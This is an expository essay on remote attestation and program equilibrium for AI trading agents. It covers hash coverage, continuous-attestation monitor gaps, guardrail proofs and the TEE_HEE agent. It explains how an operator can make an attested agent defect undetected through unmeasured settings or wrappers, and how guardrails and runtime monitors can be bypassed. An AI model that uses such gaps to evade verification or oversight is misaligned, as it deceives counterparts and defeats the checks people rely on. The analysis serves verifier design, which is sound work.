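# What a verified program hash tells you about how an agent will play, and what it leaves open

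## Program identity, program behavior and the game between attested agents

In remote attestation, trusted hardware signs a statement about the software a computer has loaded. The statement includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes, so a distant party who checks the signature learns exactly which program the computer loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document, gives the example of a bank's system that refuses to transact with any machine it cannot confirm to be in a good state. The technique also works for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes such agents as beginning to transact with one another.

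A verified hash identifies the program a stranger is running, but an agent about to deal with that stranger needs to know how it will act. In one setting, the program game, knowing the program's identity is enough to sustain cooperation. We start there because the conditions that make this work are easy to list and easy to violate. We assume throughout that the hardware, signatures and hash function are sound.

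### The trade between A and B

Two trading agents, A and B, belong to different firms. Each holds a data file that the other wants. Sending the file costs the sender 1 (the firm loses its exclusive use), and receiving a file is worth 3. They must send at the same moment, nobody holds the files in escrow, and the two will never meet again. Call sending the real file "cooperate" and sending junk "defect". If both cooperate, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. The full set of payoffs, with A's first:

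| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the game by T > R > P > S, here 3 > 2 > 0 > −1.

Suppose A chooses blind and thinks that B will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating earns A an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. Defecting earns an average of 3p, which is more by 1, the cost of sending, whatever p is. Defection therefore dominates, earning A 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if B defects. B's designer can make the same calculation, so both firms end with 0 when they could each have had 2.

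A better forecast of B's action gives A no reason to cooperate here. Even if A is certain that B will cooperate (p = 1), A's payoff is still 1 higher from defecting. A has a reason to cooperate only if B's action depends on something about A.

### Programs that read programs

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) supplied that dependence. In a program game, each designer submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other program's text as input, and its output is the action played. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's early description of the computer, in which a program is both a list of instructions to execute and a file that another program can read and compare.

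*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) distinguishes two games. The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, while their designers play a game in which each move is the choice of a program to submit. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game, meaning that no designer would gain by being the only one to switch programs.

Tennenholtz's example fits on one line: if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, named it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies, and they credit McAfee and Howard with having found the same program in the 1980s. Set it beside the two simplest programs possible, CooperateBot and DefectBot, which ignore their input. The payoffs to the designer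 who picks the row are:

| | against CliqueBot | against DefectBot | against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| CooperateBot | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose B's designer has submitted CliqueBot. If A's designer submits CliqueBot too, the texts match and A earns 2. If A's designer submits anything else, the texts differ, B defects, and A earns at most 0. Neither designer gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation in a one-shot game. CliqueBot also never sends its file to a program that defects on it.

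Duclaux and colleagues point out that two DefectBots are still a program equilibrium, since neither designer can improve on 0 by changing only their own program. To get 2 instead, both firms must have settled on the same program text beforehand. Proof that a counterpart will cooperate is also no reason to cooperate, because the right-hand column shows that the best reply to a certified CooperateBot is to defect and get 3.

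### Comparing hashes instead of texts

A and B can play this way without exchanging source code. They can compare hashes instead, because equal hashes mean equal texts. A program cannot simply contain its own hash, because writing the hash into the file would change the file. Barasz and colleagues solve the equivalent problem for full texts by quining, a standard trick by which a program reconstructs its own source. It is easier for an attested program, which can request an attestation of itself and read the hash from it.

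A's designer then reasons as follows. B's hash equals A's, so B is running A's program, which cooperates when the two hashes match. B is comparing the same two hashes, so it will cooperate. If A had been any other program, B would have defected.

Every link after the first depends on an assumption about the program. The hashed text must contain everything that determines the action. If CliqueBot uses a library file for the last step and the hash does not cover that file, B's operator can swap the library, and A earns −1 instead of the 2 it expected from the hashes.

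The program also has to be deterministic. If it cooperates with a matching hash only nine times in ten, two honest copies drawing independently still average 1.8 each. But in 9% of trades A sends its file and gets junk, and A cannot tell from the hash which trades those will be.

Finally, the program must read nothing except the other's source or its hash. The construction in Tennenholtz's main theorem shows why, though he used it for a different purpose. He proves that programs can sustain in equilibrium any payoffs that independent choices by the players could produce, provided each player does at least as well as the worst the others could force on them (here, 0). His construction gives every player the same text, but the text looks up the player's index number and acts on it. In the trade between A and B, that text could make player 1 always send and player 2 send half the time. Player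 1 then averages 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5, and player 2 averages 3 − ½ = 2.5. Neither gains by deviating, since any change of text brings punishment and a payoff of at most 0. The two programs have identical hashes but behave differently because they read different index numbers.

Tennenholtz also requires the programs to halt. He guarantees this by using a language without loops, whereas real trading agents have them.

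### One byte of difference

CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against any program that differs from it at all. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, observes that two copies will defect on each other if one has an added comment, which doesn't change what the program does, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine another community of programmers writing a slightly different CliqueBot, and the two versions again defect on each other.

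The stray comment cuts A's and B's payoffs from 2 each to 0. If agents in a large market meet at random, and half run one build of CliqueBot and half run another, only half the meetings produce a trade and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1. With ten equally common builds, it falls to 0.2. All of these agents would have cooperated with each other on any sensible reading of their code.

The obvious patch is a list. Barasz and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with any text on an approved list, and attestation systems already support this: Birkholz and colleagues allow a check for membership in a set of known-good values as well as a check for equality. But lists of hashes run into a circle. If A's text contains B's hash, then A's hash depends on B's. If B's text also contains A's hash, neither designer can finish first. The lists have to live somewhere outside the hashed text,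 and then the hash no longer covers them. Someone must also decide which programs belong on the list, and Barasz and colleagues note that only programs that will cooperate back should go on it. That takes knowledge of what the programs do, which was the thing the hash comparison was supposed to replace. (Programs that search for a proof of the other's cooperation avoid the textual comparison altogether, at a price that Step 4 takes up.)

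A hash mismatch is therefore weak evidence that two programs behave differently, and a match guarantees the same behavior only under the assumptions above.

### How an attestation comes about

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the attester, which produces evidence about itself, the verifier, which appraises the evidence, and the relying party, which acts on the appraisal. They allow one machine to fill several of these roles. Here B, the counterpart, is the attester, and A is both the verifier and the relying party. "Verifier" will therefore mean whoever checks the attestation and must then choose an action, whether that is A or A's designer. The procedure has five steps.

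1. B's operator loads the program into a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.
2. The layer underneath hashes the program before starting it. In a layered machine the read-only boot code hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can hash the application. The resulting hash is the measurement.
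3. A sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that A has just generated.
4. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement and the nonce, with a key that the platform protects.
5. A checks the signature against the platform's published certificates, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with an expected value. Ideally A has computed that value itself from the published source.

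Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran this procedure for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so that users could confirm that a guardrail, a filter on the agent's actions and replies, had been running. Changing one line of the guardrail's code produced a mismatched measurement in all 10 trials, and changing a random byte of the signed document invalidated the signature in all 100. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took about 5, so A has no reason to skip the check to save time. The trials confirm that the procedure detects altered code, but not that unaltered code behaves safely, and Jin and colleagues warn that their proof of a guardrail is not a proof of safety.

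The nonce proves that the hardware signed the attestation after A asked for it, which rules out the replay of an old one. But Birkholz and colleagues caution that the measured values may date from long before the signature, for instance from when the machine booted, and that the machine's state may change immediately afterwards. A therefore learns only which program B's machine loaded at some earlier time.

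Having B attest to its action instead of its code would not secure the trade. In the system of Jin and colleagues, the signed document also covers a hash of the input and the agent's response, so the user can confirm which program produced that response. But A and B move at the same time, so B has no response to sign when A has to decide. If B instead went first and proved that it had sent its file, A would still earn more by sending junk (3) than by sending its own file (2).

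### What the hash fixes

Jin and colleagues write an attested output as r = f(x, s), where f is the public program, x the public input and s a secret input that the user never sees. The measurement covers f. For a trading agent it helps to split things more finely and write B's action as

$$a_B = F(c, g, x, s, e, \omega)$$

where c is the code, g the configuration, x the inputs (A's hash among them), s the stored state left over from earlier dealings, e the replies from outside services, and ω the random numbers drawn during the run. The measurement fixes c. It leaves the other five open, except where B's designer has put some of them inside the measured program.

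From the hash alone, A can therefore narrow the other agent's action only to the set of actions that F can return for this c as the other arguments vary. If that set contains only "cooperate", A can be certain of cooperation. This is the case for CliqueBot because its action depends only on c and x, and A knows x, which is its own hash. For most programs, the set contains both actions.

Here is a plausible B, with nothing malicious in it and no randomness. C and D stand for cooperate and defect.

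```
def B(hash_A):
    if hash_A not in config.approved:    return D
    if state.losses > config.limit:      return D
    if credit_service(hash_A) != "ok":   return D
    return C
```

Suppose the measurement covers only these five lines, and A is on the approved list. A checks the hash, finds it correct, and sends its file.

| Loss limit (configuration) | Losses so far (state) | Credit service's reply | B's action | A's payoff |
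|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | ok | cooperate | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | ok | defect | −1 |
| 10 | 12 | ok | defect | −1 |
| 10 | 4 | unknown | defect | −1 |

All four rows carry the same valid attestation. B's operator could have chosen the second row after the measurement in order to collect 3. Duclaux and colleagues call this an undetectable deviation, meaning a change in what a player's program does that doesn't change what the other player observes. They prove that if both players can always make such a change, from any submitted program to any action they want, then the equilibria in which designers do not randomize over programs produce exactly the outcomes of the original game without programs. For A and B, that means both defect and get 0, even though both attestations are valid.

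Not every agent is that slippery, and A's problem is to find out how slippery this one is. The verifier's task breaks into six steps:

1. Find out what the hash covers, and so which arguments of F besides the code are fixed.
2. Trace the inputs and outside services that can still change the action.
3. Try to establish from the source code what the program will do, given what the earlier steps leave open.
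4. Work out what happens when each program reasons about the other, since B's action may depend on what B can establish about A.
5. If the action comes out of a neural network, judge what its known weights reveal about its behavior.
6. Decide whether the remaining uncertainty is small enough to cooperate at these payoffs, and design A so that its counterparts can answer the same questions about it.

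## Step 1: find out what the hash covers

A measurement is a hash of particular bytes at a particular moment, but neither can be read from the hash itself. A valid attestation may cover a whole machine, down to the weights of its language model, or only a thin wrapper around an agent that nobody outside the firm has seen. To find out what went into the hash, A has to read the build instructions and the platform's documentation and, if it can, recompute the hash.

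For a trading agent like B, the parts to look for are the firmware, the system image (which holds the operating system's kernel and libraries), and the agent's own code. If a language model makes the decisions, they also include its weights, any adapters (small files of extra weights that retune a model for a task), and the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. The remaining parts are the agent's tools and the secrets that its operator loads after start-up, such as passwords or private settings. Any of these can turn cooperation into defection. For example, a line in the system prompt can tell the model to send junk to first-time partners, with the same effect as a change to the code.

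Protecting one of these parts does not protect the others. In *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi note that an agent's memory, its tools and the path between processor and graphics chip may all lie outside the attested area even when the model runs inside it. They also stress that the evidence is useful only to a verifier who can interpret it. If A cannot trace B's hash to source code, A can tell whether B has changed since yesterday but not what code B runs.

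### Evidence from loading and evidence from the running program

A's nonce proves that the signature is new, but the signed measurement may be months old. In most current practice, a machine is checked once, usually at boot, and then assumed to stay the same, according to *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the American research organization MITRE.

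Their remedy is to keep collecting evidence while the program runs. They sort the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | What the evidence covers | When the machine gathers it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Genuine hardware, firmware versions, hashes of the bootloader and kernel, debugging switched off | At boot |
| Image | Container images (packaged applications with their libraries), model files, every executable loaded at boot | At boot, and at events such as a container starting |
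| Runtime | Hashes of key kernel tables, kernel modules, new executables, new processes, network connections | Repeatedly, every 60 seconds by default |

Only the runtime layer gives evidence about what B is doing now, and even that evidence can be a minute old, which is enough time to change a setting and make a trade. Spina and colleagues also list gaps in this layer. The basic kernel checks miss hooks, which are code that an attacker attaches to a kernel function without altering the monitored tables. The behavioral checks miss anything that stays within the program's normal profile.

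B's loss limit falls into that second gap. Suppose the limit is stored in a settings file outside the container image. Changing it from 10 to 3 loads no new executable, starts no process and doesn't alter the kernel's tables. The runtime checks are designed to detect intrusions, not an operator's changes to its own settings, so they would very likely pass. But B, with four losses already recorded, would now defect.

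A would not see the raw evidence. In this framework, a component inside or next to the protected area compares the evidence with a baseline of expected values and publishes a signed verdict for each layer: pass, fail or, at the runtime layer, alert. Spina and colleagues keep the evidence inside because it exposes memory layouts and process lists, and because a kernel check can involve gigabytes of data.

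The meaning of a pass therefore depends on who wrote the baseline. The platform's vendor sets the expected values for the kernel, and its customers cannot override them. But the operator of the application sets the expected values for its own containers and decides what counts as normal behavior at runtime. In A's case that operator is B's firm, so a pass means B is running what B's firm declared, which may include a rule for cheating A.

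A pass can also be based on fewer layers than A thinks, because operators may adopt the framework in stages and an inactive layer doesn't count against the overall verdict. The framework requires operators to disclose the active layers, the interval between checks and the known gaps in coverage. A should read that disclosure before it reads the verdict.

### A measured wrapper around a private agent

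Jin and colleagues designed proof-of-guardrail to leave the agent out of the measurement. It is for developers who want to prove to users that a public guardrail is filtering their agent, but don't want to publish the agent because its system prompt may be a trade secret.

The order of events resolves the conflict. The developer first builds an image that contains a small Linux system, the software the agent needs, the guardrail with its settings, and a start-up script. The hardware measures this image as it loads. Only afterwards does the wrapper take in the private agent, as the secret input s in r = f(x, s). From then on, all of the agent's traffic with its language model goes through a proxy inside the enclave, where the guardrail inspects inputs, tool calls and replies. (The model itself runs elsewhere, at an outside provider, a dependence that belongs to Step 2.)

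Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks: altering the guardrail's code, altering the signed document, and changing the reply after it was signed. When they changed the reply, its hash failed to match in all 100 attempts. Each attack changes something that the measurement or the signature covers. They did not simulate replacing the private agent, which could not have produced a mismatch because the design lets any agent run under the same hash.

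The protection slowed the guardrails and the agent's replies by 25 to 38 percent. On one set of test questions, the average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. These percentages are rough because individual times varied widely. A person chatting with the agent would hardly mind the delay. The expense may matter more, since the machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the same agent. The main reason is that the enclave has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory.

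The attested guardrail also makes many mistakes. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on a public collection of toxic and harmless chats. It caught 54 percent of the unsafe content, and 59 percent of what it flagged was unsafe. The F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.56 for unsafe content, against 0.88 for safe content. A valid proof shows that the filter ran, even when it missed unsafe content.

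Jin and colleagues warn that proof of a guardrail is not proof of safety, partly because of these misses. Their other reasons concern the developer directly. The guardrail has to be open source so that users can compute its hash, so a malicious developer can study it and find inputs that get past it. A flaw in the wrapper could also let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. They suggest allowing only prompts to be loaded late, because prompts cannot execute. In their chat demonstration, the signed document also omits the user's question, so it ties the reply to the guardrail but not to what the user asked.

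The same design could be used in the trade between A and B. Suppose B's wrapper holds the real file, inspects whatever B's private agent tries to send, and substitutes the real file whenever it detects junk. If the wrapper has Llama Guard 3's detection rate of 54 percent, and the private agent always tries to send junk while A cooperates, A averages 0.54 × 2 − 0.46 × 1 = 0.62. B averages 0.54 × 2 + 0.46 × 3 = 2.46, more than the 2 it would earn by sending the real file. If B's operator has the filter's source code and refines the junk until it always passes, A's payoff falls to −1.

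A wrapper that always sent the real file, regardless of the private agent's output, would not have this problem. The hash would still not cover the agent, but the agent could not affect the action. So an unmeasured component matters to A only if the measured program lets it influence the choice between cooperating and defecting.

### Designs that measure more of the agent

Other designs measure the agent too. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine with a protected graphics chip attached. Omega's attestation covers the platform and the agent's code, model, adapters and inputs.

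Omega avoids hashing all this for every request by reusing earlier measurements. At start-up, the hardware measures a small trusted monitor. Each further layer goes into a running record as it loads, and the boot stops if a layer doesn't match its reference value. A user checks this platform evidence once. When an application first runs, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy (the rules for which tools and agents it may contact) and stores the results. After each run, it hashes only the new input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these hashes with the stored measurements in a single report. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

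This covers most of what A would want to see. Outside services are not measured, although the policy can restrict which ones the agent may contact. Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component keeps behaving as measured after Omega validates it, and they do not defend against its later compromise.

B's memory of earlier dealings is another exception. Omega encrypts an agent's long-term memory and uses a counter to detect whether someone has restored an old copy, but the report doesn't list that memory among the things it measures. A could be confident that nobody had tampered with B's record of losses without knowing whether it showed 4 or 12.

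The full report also arrives too late for a simultaneous trade, because it comes back with the result, after the agent has acted. A would need the hashes of B's code, model and policy before the move, so Omega would have to issue that part of the report early.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system that checks the parts closest to an agent's behavior but not the machine the agent runs on. Before an agent acts, the system compares the agent's model with the approved model, a designated tool with the approved tool, and a hash of the agent's system prompt with the approved hash.

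The tests used a simulated group of organizations and ran most attacks 75 times across five language models and different wordings. A panel of five models, four of which were also under test, judged the outcomes. When an attacker replaced the agent's model, earlier defenses such as certificates and signed requests stopped none of the attempts, and the new check stopped all of them. The substitute did the job it was given, so nothing in its replies exposed the swap. The share of attacks stopped rose from 27 to 100 percent for a tampered system prompt and from 81 to 100 percent for a tampered tool. These results support measuring models and prompts explicitly, since you can't verify either from a valid certificate and an ordinary-looking reply.

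Nguyen and Husain don't establish that A could rely on B's report. They measure no binaries, containers or host machines, and their prototype uses no trusted hardware. The host reports its own measurements, so a dishonest host can report whatever the other side expects. The tool check compares the names of the tool's module and function, so it would presumably pass a rewritten function that kept its old name. In the simulation, the check runs only once, when a request enters, and agents further along the chain go unchecked.

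The experiments also differ importantly from A's situation, because in them the organization receiving a request checked its own agent, not the caller's. Nguyen and Husain have released a software package in which the receiver checks the caller's agent, as A would have to check B, but their results come from the simulation, not the package. In the package, the caller's own certificate authority records the approved model, tools and prompt hash. A therefore has to work out what those approved values would make B do, because a match shows only that B's firm is running what it approved.

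| | Jin and colleagues | Bodea and colleagues | Nguyen and Husain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System software | Measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Developer's agent | Loaded later, unmeasured | Measured | Prompt hash and one tool's name |
| Model | Outside the enclave | Measured | Compared with the approved model |
| Adapters | Not measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Memory of past dealings | Not measured | Protected, but not in the report | Not measured |
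| Source of the evidence | Trusted hardware | Trusted hardware | The agent's host |

A would do best if it had Omega's coverage before the move. Even then, it would have to find out whether anything outside that coverage can change B's action.

### The theorem on undetectable deviations

One leftover is enough to end cooperation. The reason lies in the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues on undetectable deviations, which needs a precise statement here. Let a "program" be everything that B's operator loads, measured or not, and let h(π) be the hash that A sees when B runs program π. B has undetectable deviations if, for every program π it might submit, everything it might observe about A, and every action x, there is another program ρ such that

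- h(ρ) = h(π), so A cannot distinguish the two, and
- ρ plays x when it observes what B observes about A.

If both players have undetectable deviations, then the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those without randomizing) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

1. Take any pure program equilibrium, and call the actions it produces a for A and b for B.
2. Let x be B's best reply to a in the original game. By assumption, B has a program with its present hash that plays x against A.
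3. Suppose B switches to it. A sees the same hash and still plays a, so B now gets the highest payoff that anyone can get against a.
4. In an equilibrium no switch raises B's payoff. B was therefore getting that highest payoff already, and b is a best reply to a.

The same argument with the players swapped shows that a is a best reply to b, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, two programs can play any pure Nash equilibrium by ignoring their input and each playing its part. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one such equilibrium, mutual defection.

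### One hidden bit

The smallest possible leftover is a single bit in a settings file that the hash does not cover. At 0, B's program cooperates with A. At 1, it defects against everyone. B's payoffs are:

| | Bit at 0 | Bit at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's program cooperates with this hash | 2 | 3 |
| A's program defects against this hash | −1 | 0 |

Flipping the bit earns B 1 more in either row. It cannot affect which row applies, because A's program receives the same hash whether or not the bit is flipped. B's designer is therefore choosing an action against an opponent who cannot react, as in the original game. A's designer can work this out and so writes a program that defects against the hash, and both firms end with 0.

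The four steps above use only B's freedom to deviate, so publishing every byte of A doesn't change the result. Duclaux and colleagues state this half of the result separately: a player with undetectable deviations plays a best reply in every pure program equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to either action is to defect, so B defects. A would then get −1 by cooperating, while its designer can guarantee at least 0 by submitting DefectBot. Mutual defection is therefore the only outcome left.

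Randomizing does not help either, because this bit makes B defect whatever B observes, which is more than the theorem requires. If B's designer picks at random among several programs and some of them cooperate, the designer can flip the bit in each of those. This adds 1 to B's payoff in every trade where B would have cooperated, without changing A's choices. B therefore does not cooperate in any equilibrium, randomized or not.

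B's firm also loses, getting 0 per trade instead of the 2 it could have had without the bit. An honest firm that never meant to touch the setting loses as much as a dishonest one, so B's designer has a reason to make the hash cover the bit too.

The argument assumes that designers care only about the payoffs in the table. A firm that expects to be sued over junk files, or to meet A again, has payoffs that the table leaves out. The theorem also requires every program that B could submit to have a hidden alternative. If B can offer even one version whose hash covers everything that affects its action, A can cooperate with that hash and refuse all others.

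Duclaux and colleagues give a counting test for the condition. Each hash must be shared by at least as many programs as there are actions. With two actions and 1,000 possible programs, A can see at most 500 different hashes if the condition holds. If A sees 501, at least one of them belongs to a single program, and B cannot deviate from that program undetected. Seeing 500 or fewer doesn't prove that B can deviate undetected from every program, because two programs with the same hash may also play the same way.

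Duclaux and colleagues also consider the case where A tests B's behavior instead of measuring its settings. If A sees only B's replies to a set of test inputs, B can behave well on those and differently on others. Testing deters B only if B cannot tell a test from a real trade. With the hidden bit, B doesn't even need to recognize the test, because its operator can wait for A to finish testing and then flip the bit.

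### Measuring everything

Having the hash cover everything is plainly right for a single bit, but for a whole agent it creates problems with secrecy, updates and size.

A hash can bind B to a private file without revealing the file. But A can work out a short secret by trying every possibility. If the file holds only one bit, A can hash both versions and see which one matches. B's firm can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, but then A knows only that B cannot change the setting unnoticed, not whether the setting is cooperative or hostile. To find that out, A would need someone it trusts to read the file and vouch for the hash, or B's firm would have to publish the part of the file that affects the trade.

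The more components the hash covers, the more often it changes, because an update to any of them changes it. Suppose each component gets an update at random times, once every four weeks on average, that A refreshes its list of accepted hashes every week, and that a mismatch means no trade. With one measured component, B's current hash is on the list about 88 percent of the time, and each firm averages 1.77 per attempted trade instead of 2. With eight components, which make the agent fully transparent, the hash is on the list only 43 percent of the time and the average falls to 0.86.

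A could let B update as often as it liked by accepting any version with the right signature, but the signing key has to belong to someone who can recognize a hostile version and would refuse to sign it. If A's program checks only the signature and B's own firm holds the key, the firm can sign a cooperative version today and a hostile one tomorrow. A then can't distinguish between any of the programs B might run, which is the hidden bit problem on a larger scale.

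The size of the model matters mostly at the first measurement. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Hashing it at one gigabyte per second takes more than two minutes, far longer than checking a finished attestation. Omega measures once and stores the result, which makes the delay acceptable for an agent that runs all day, but an agent that starts up for a single trade incurs the whole delay for that trade. Even a full hash of the weights establishes only which model B uses. Step 5 covers how to judge that model's behavior.

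Running state is hard to measure for another reason. B's count of losses, like most of its memory, changes as B trades. Even if A received a hash of that state every second, it would have no expected value to compare it with. A would need to read the count directly, or rely on measured code that reads the count and reports it truthfully.

A should ask that the measurement cover only what can change B's action, and that the measured code keep everything else from affecting the decision. In the five-line program for B, the designer can write the loss limit into the program text. A limit of 10 and a limit of 3 then produce different hashes, and A can refuse the second. The list of approved partners is harder to move into the program, because two programs cannot each contain the other's hash. The loss count and the credit service's reply still determine whether B cooperates or defects, even when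 the hash is valid. Both reach the program while it runs, so measuring more at loading would not cover them.

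## Step 2: trace the inputs and outside services that can change the action

Suppose B's designer has done everything that Step 1 asks. The hash covers all of B's code, the loss limit is part of the program text, and A has recomputed the hash from the published source. B may still defect, because its action depends on what it reads while it runs. Here is a fuller version of B, with constants from the measured text in capitals:

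```
def B(hash_A, message):
    if hash_A not in approved_list():       return D
    if saved_state.losses > MAX_LOSSES:     return D
    if clock() > CLOSING_TIME:              return D
    if price_feed(MY_FILE) > MAX_PRICE:     return D
    if credit_service(hash_A) != "ok":      return D
    return hosted_model(PROMPT, message)    # C or D
```

B keeps its file if it could sell the file elsewhere for more than the maximum price. The last line sends A's message to a language model that another company runs, and B plays whatever the model answers. The action depends on eight outside values: A's hash, A's message, the approved list, the loss count, the time, the price, the credit service's reply and the model's reply.

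How much A should worry about each value depends on who controls it. B's operator controls the list, the saved state and probably the clock. Each of these works like the hidden bit in Step 1, so A has to assume that the operator will use it to make B defect, since defection gives the operator the best outcome.

The price feed, the credit service and the model's provider have no stake in the trade, so A can treat their values as random. If each value is independently favorable 95 percent of the time, B cooperates in 0.95³ = 86 percent of trades, and A averages 3 × 0.857 − 1 = 1.57 by sending its file. This estimate does not hold if B's firm owns or has an arrangement with one of these services.

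### How to trace a decision back to its inputs

A starts at the lines that return an action and works backward. For every condition that separates C from D, A checks where each value came from. If another line of the program computed it, A traces that line's inputs the same way. Each trail ends either at a constant in the measured text or at something the program read from outside, and A lists all the outside inputs. For language-model agents, the survey by Forough and colleagues gives a useful checklist: user messages, retrieved documents, tool results, stored memory and messages from other agents.

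Missing replies also belong on the list. If the credit service is down, B gets no "ok" and defects against a good partner. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, an interview study about agents that hold their own keys and money, note that a company hosting a model can halt an agent instantly by banning its account. Delays matter too, because B's operator can hold back A's message until after closing time without falsifying anything. The trace should also continue past the return statement, because even if B returns C and sends the real file, the operator runs the network that carries the file and can drop it.

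A, or B's designer on A's behalf, can then deal with each value in one of five ways:

- Fix it. The designer writes the value into the measured program, as Step 1 did with the loss limit.
- Record it. The measured code reads the value before the trade, signs the reading, sends it to A and then uses that same reading in its decision.
- Limit its range. The measured code rejects values that would tip the decision, or removes their power to tip it.
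- Attest its source. The outside service runs on trusted hardware too, and B's code accepts replies only from a version with a known hash.
- Trust it. A names the party that controls the value and accepts the risk.

Attesting a source usually leaves A with another source to check. An attested credit service still answers from a database that somebody fills in, so A has to trace that data too, and the tracing normally ends with a person or a firm. Hu and colleagues observe that systems built to avoid trusting any single party often only move the trust to code, hardware or whoever governs them.

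For B, the trace comes out like this:

| Value | Who can change it | When B defects | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's hash | A | Not on the list | Nothing, since A knows it |
| Approved list | B's operator | A is missing | Record A's entry before the trade |
| Loss count | B's operator, by restarting B from an old file | Above the limit | Record it, and guard against restarts |
| Clock | B's operator | After closing time | Limit it: cancel late trades instead of defecting |
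| Price | The price feed | Above the maximum | Record a signed, recent price |
| Credit service's reply | The credit service | Anything but "ok" | Attest the service or trust it |
| A's message | A, or whoever wrote text that A passes on | The model answers D | Limit it to a few numbers |
| Model's reply | The model's provider | The reply is D | Fix the model inside the measured program, or else attest or trust the provider |

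Most of this comes down to one change in B's design. B can run all its checks, including the call to the model, before the trade begins. If any check fails, B cancels, neither side sends anything and both get 0. If they all pass, B signs a statement that it is ready, and from then on its code can only send the real file. (Readiness must still depend on A's hash. Otherwise A would do best to send junk, a problem for Step 4.)

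With the same 95 percent figures and the operator's values fixed, A now averages 2 × 0.857 = 1.71 and never gets −1. B's firm also averages 1.71, but it would have averaged 2.14 under the original design if A always sent its file. So B's firm may prefer the original design if it thinks A won't check, and A should insist on the tighter one.

### TEE_HEE: an agent with sole control of its accounts

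TEE_HEE was an agent that posted on X. Nous Research, an AI developer, released it on October 29, 2024, with Teleport, a team at the Ethereum research company Flashbots. They wanted to prove that no human was behind the posts. With most such accounts, the developer holds the password and can post anything in the agent's name.

The agent ran in a virtual machine protected by Intel's trusted hardware, and the builders began by handing it an email account with no recovery options. Nous Research describes the rest of the handover:

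1. The program changed the email password to one that it had generated itself and that never left the protected machine.
2. It did the same with the X account, linked that account to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It then obtained an attestation containing the hash of the whole virtual machine image and its start-up parameters, along with the name of the X account.

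The measured code requests the attestation only after it has changed the password, so a valid attestation with the account's name in it proves that the takeover had already happened. This is better evidence than a program hash alone, which would show only that the program was capable of taking over an account.

The accounts, the agent's memory database and the loop that made it post every 30 minutes were all inside the protected machine. The language model was not. The loop sent its queries to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models run by many companies, and Nous Research states plainly that it relied on OpenRouter to execute them faithfully. So the attestation covered the code that requested the words and the password needed to post them, but the words came from outside. (The guardrail system in Step 1 depends on an outside model in the same way.)

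Several parties could therefore still influence what appeared on the account:

- OpenRouter, or the company behind the model, could have changed a reply or used a different model.
- The creators could switch the machine off at any time. Seven days after launch, the program would also print the account's credentials to a log so that they could take the account back.
- X ran the account's database and could have suspended the account or removed posts.
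- The email provider, Cock.li, could presumably have read a password-reset message and used it. The builders had considered running a mail server inside the protected machine, which would have closed this route.
- Users of X could have influenced the posts if the loop put their messages into the model's prompt. The agent's access token did allow it to read posts and direct messages.

Nous Research discloses the dependence on OpenRouter and the creators' powers. The other routes follow from the design. Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, a post from the company whose software ran the virtual machine, claimed that anyone could confirm the agent was operating "without interference from any third party". That claim is reasonable for the code and, for the first week, the password, but too strong for the agent's posts. If TEE_HEE had been A's trading partner and had used its model to decide whether to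 cooperate, A could have verified every line of the loop and still not known what the model would output.

### Which server answered, and which model ran

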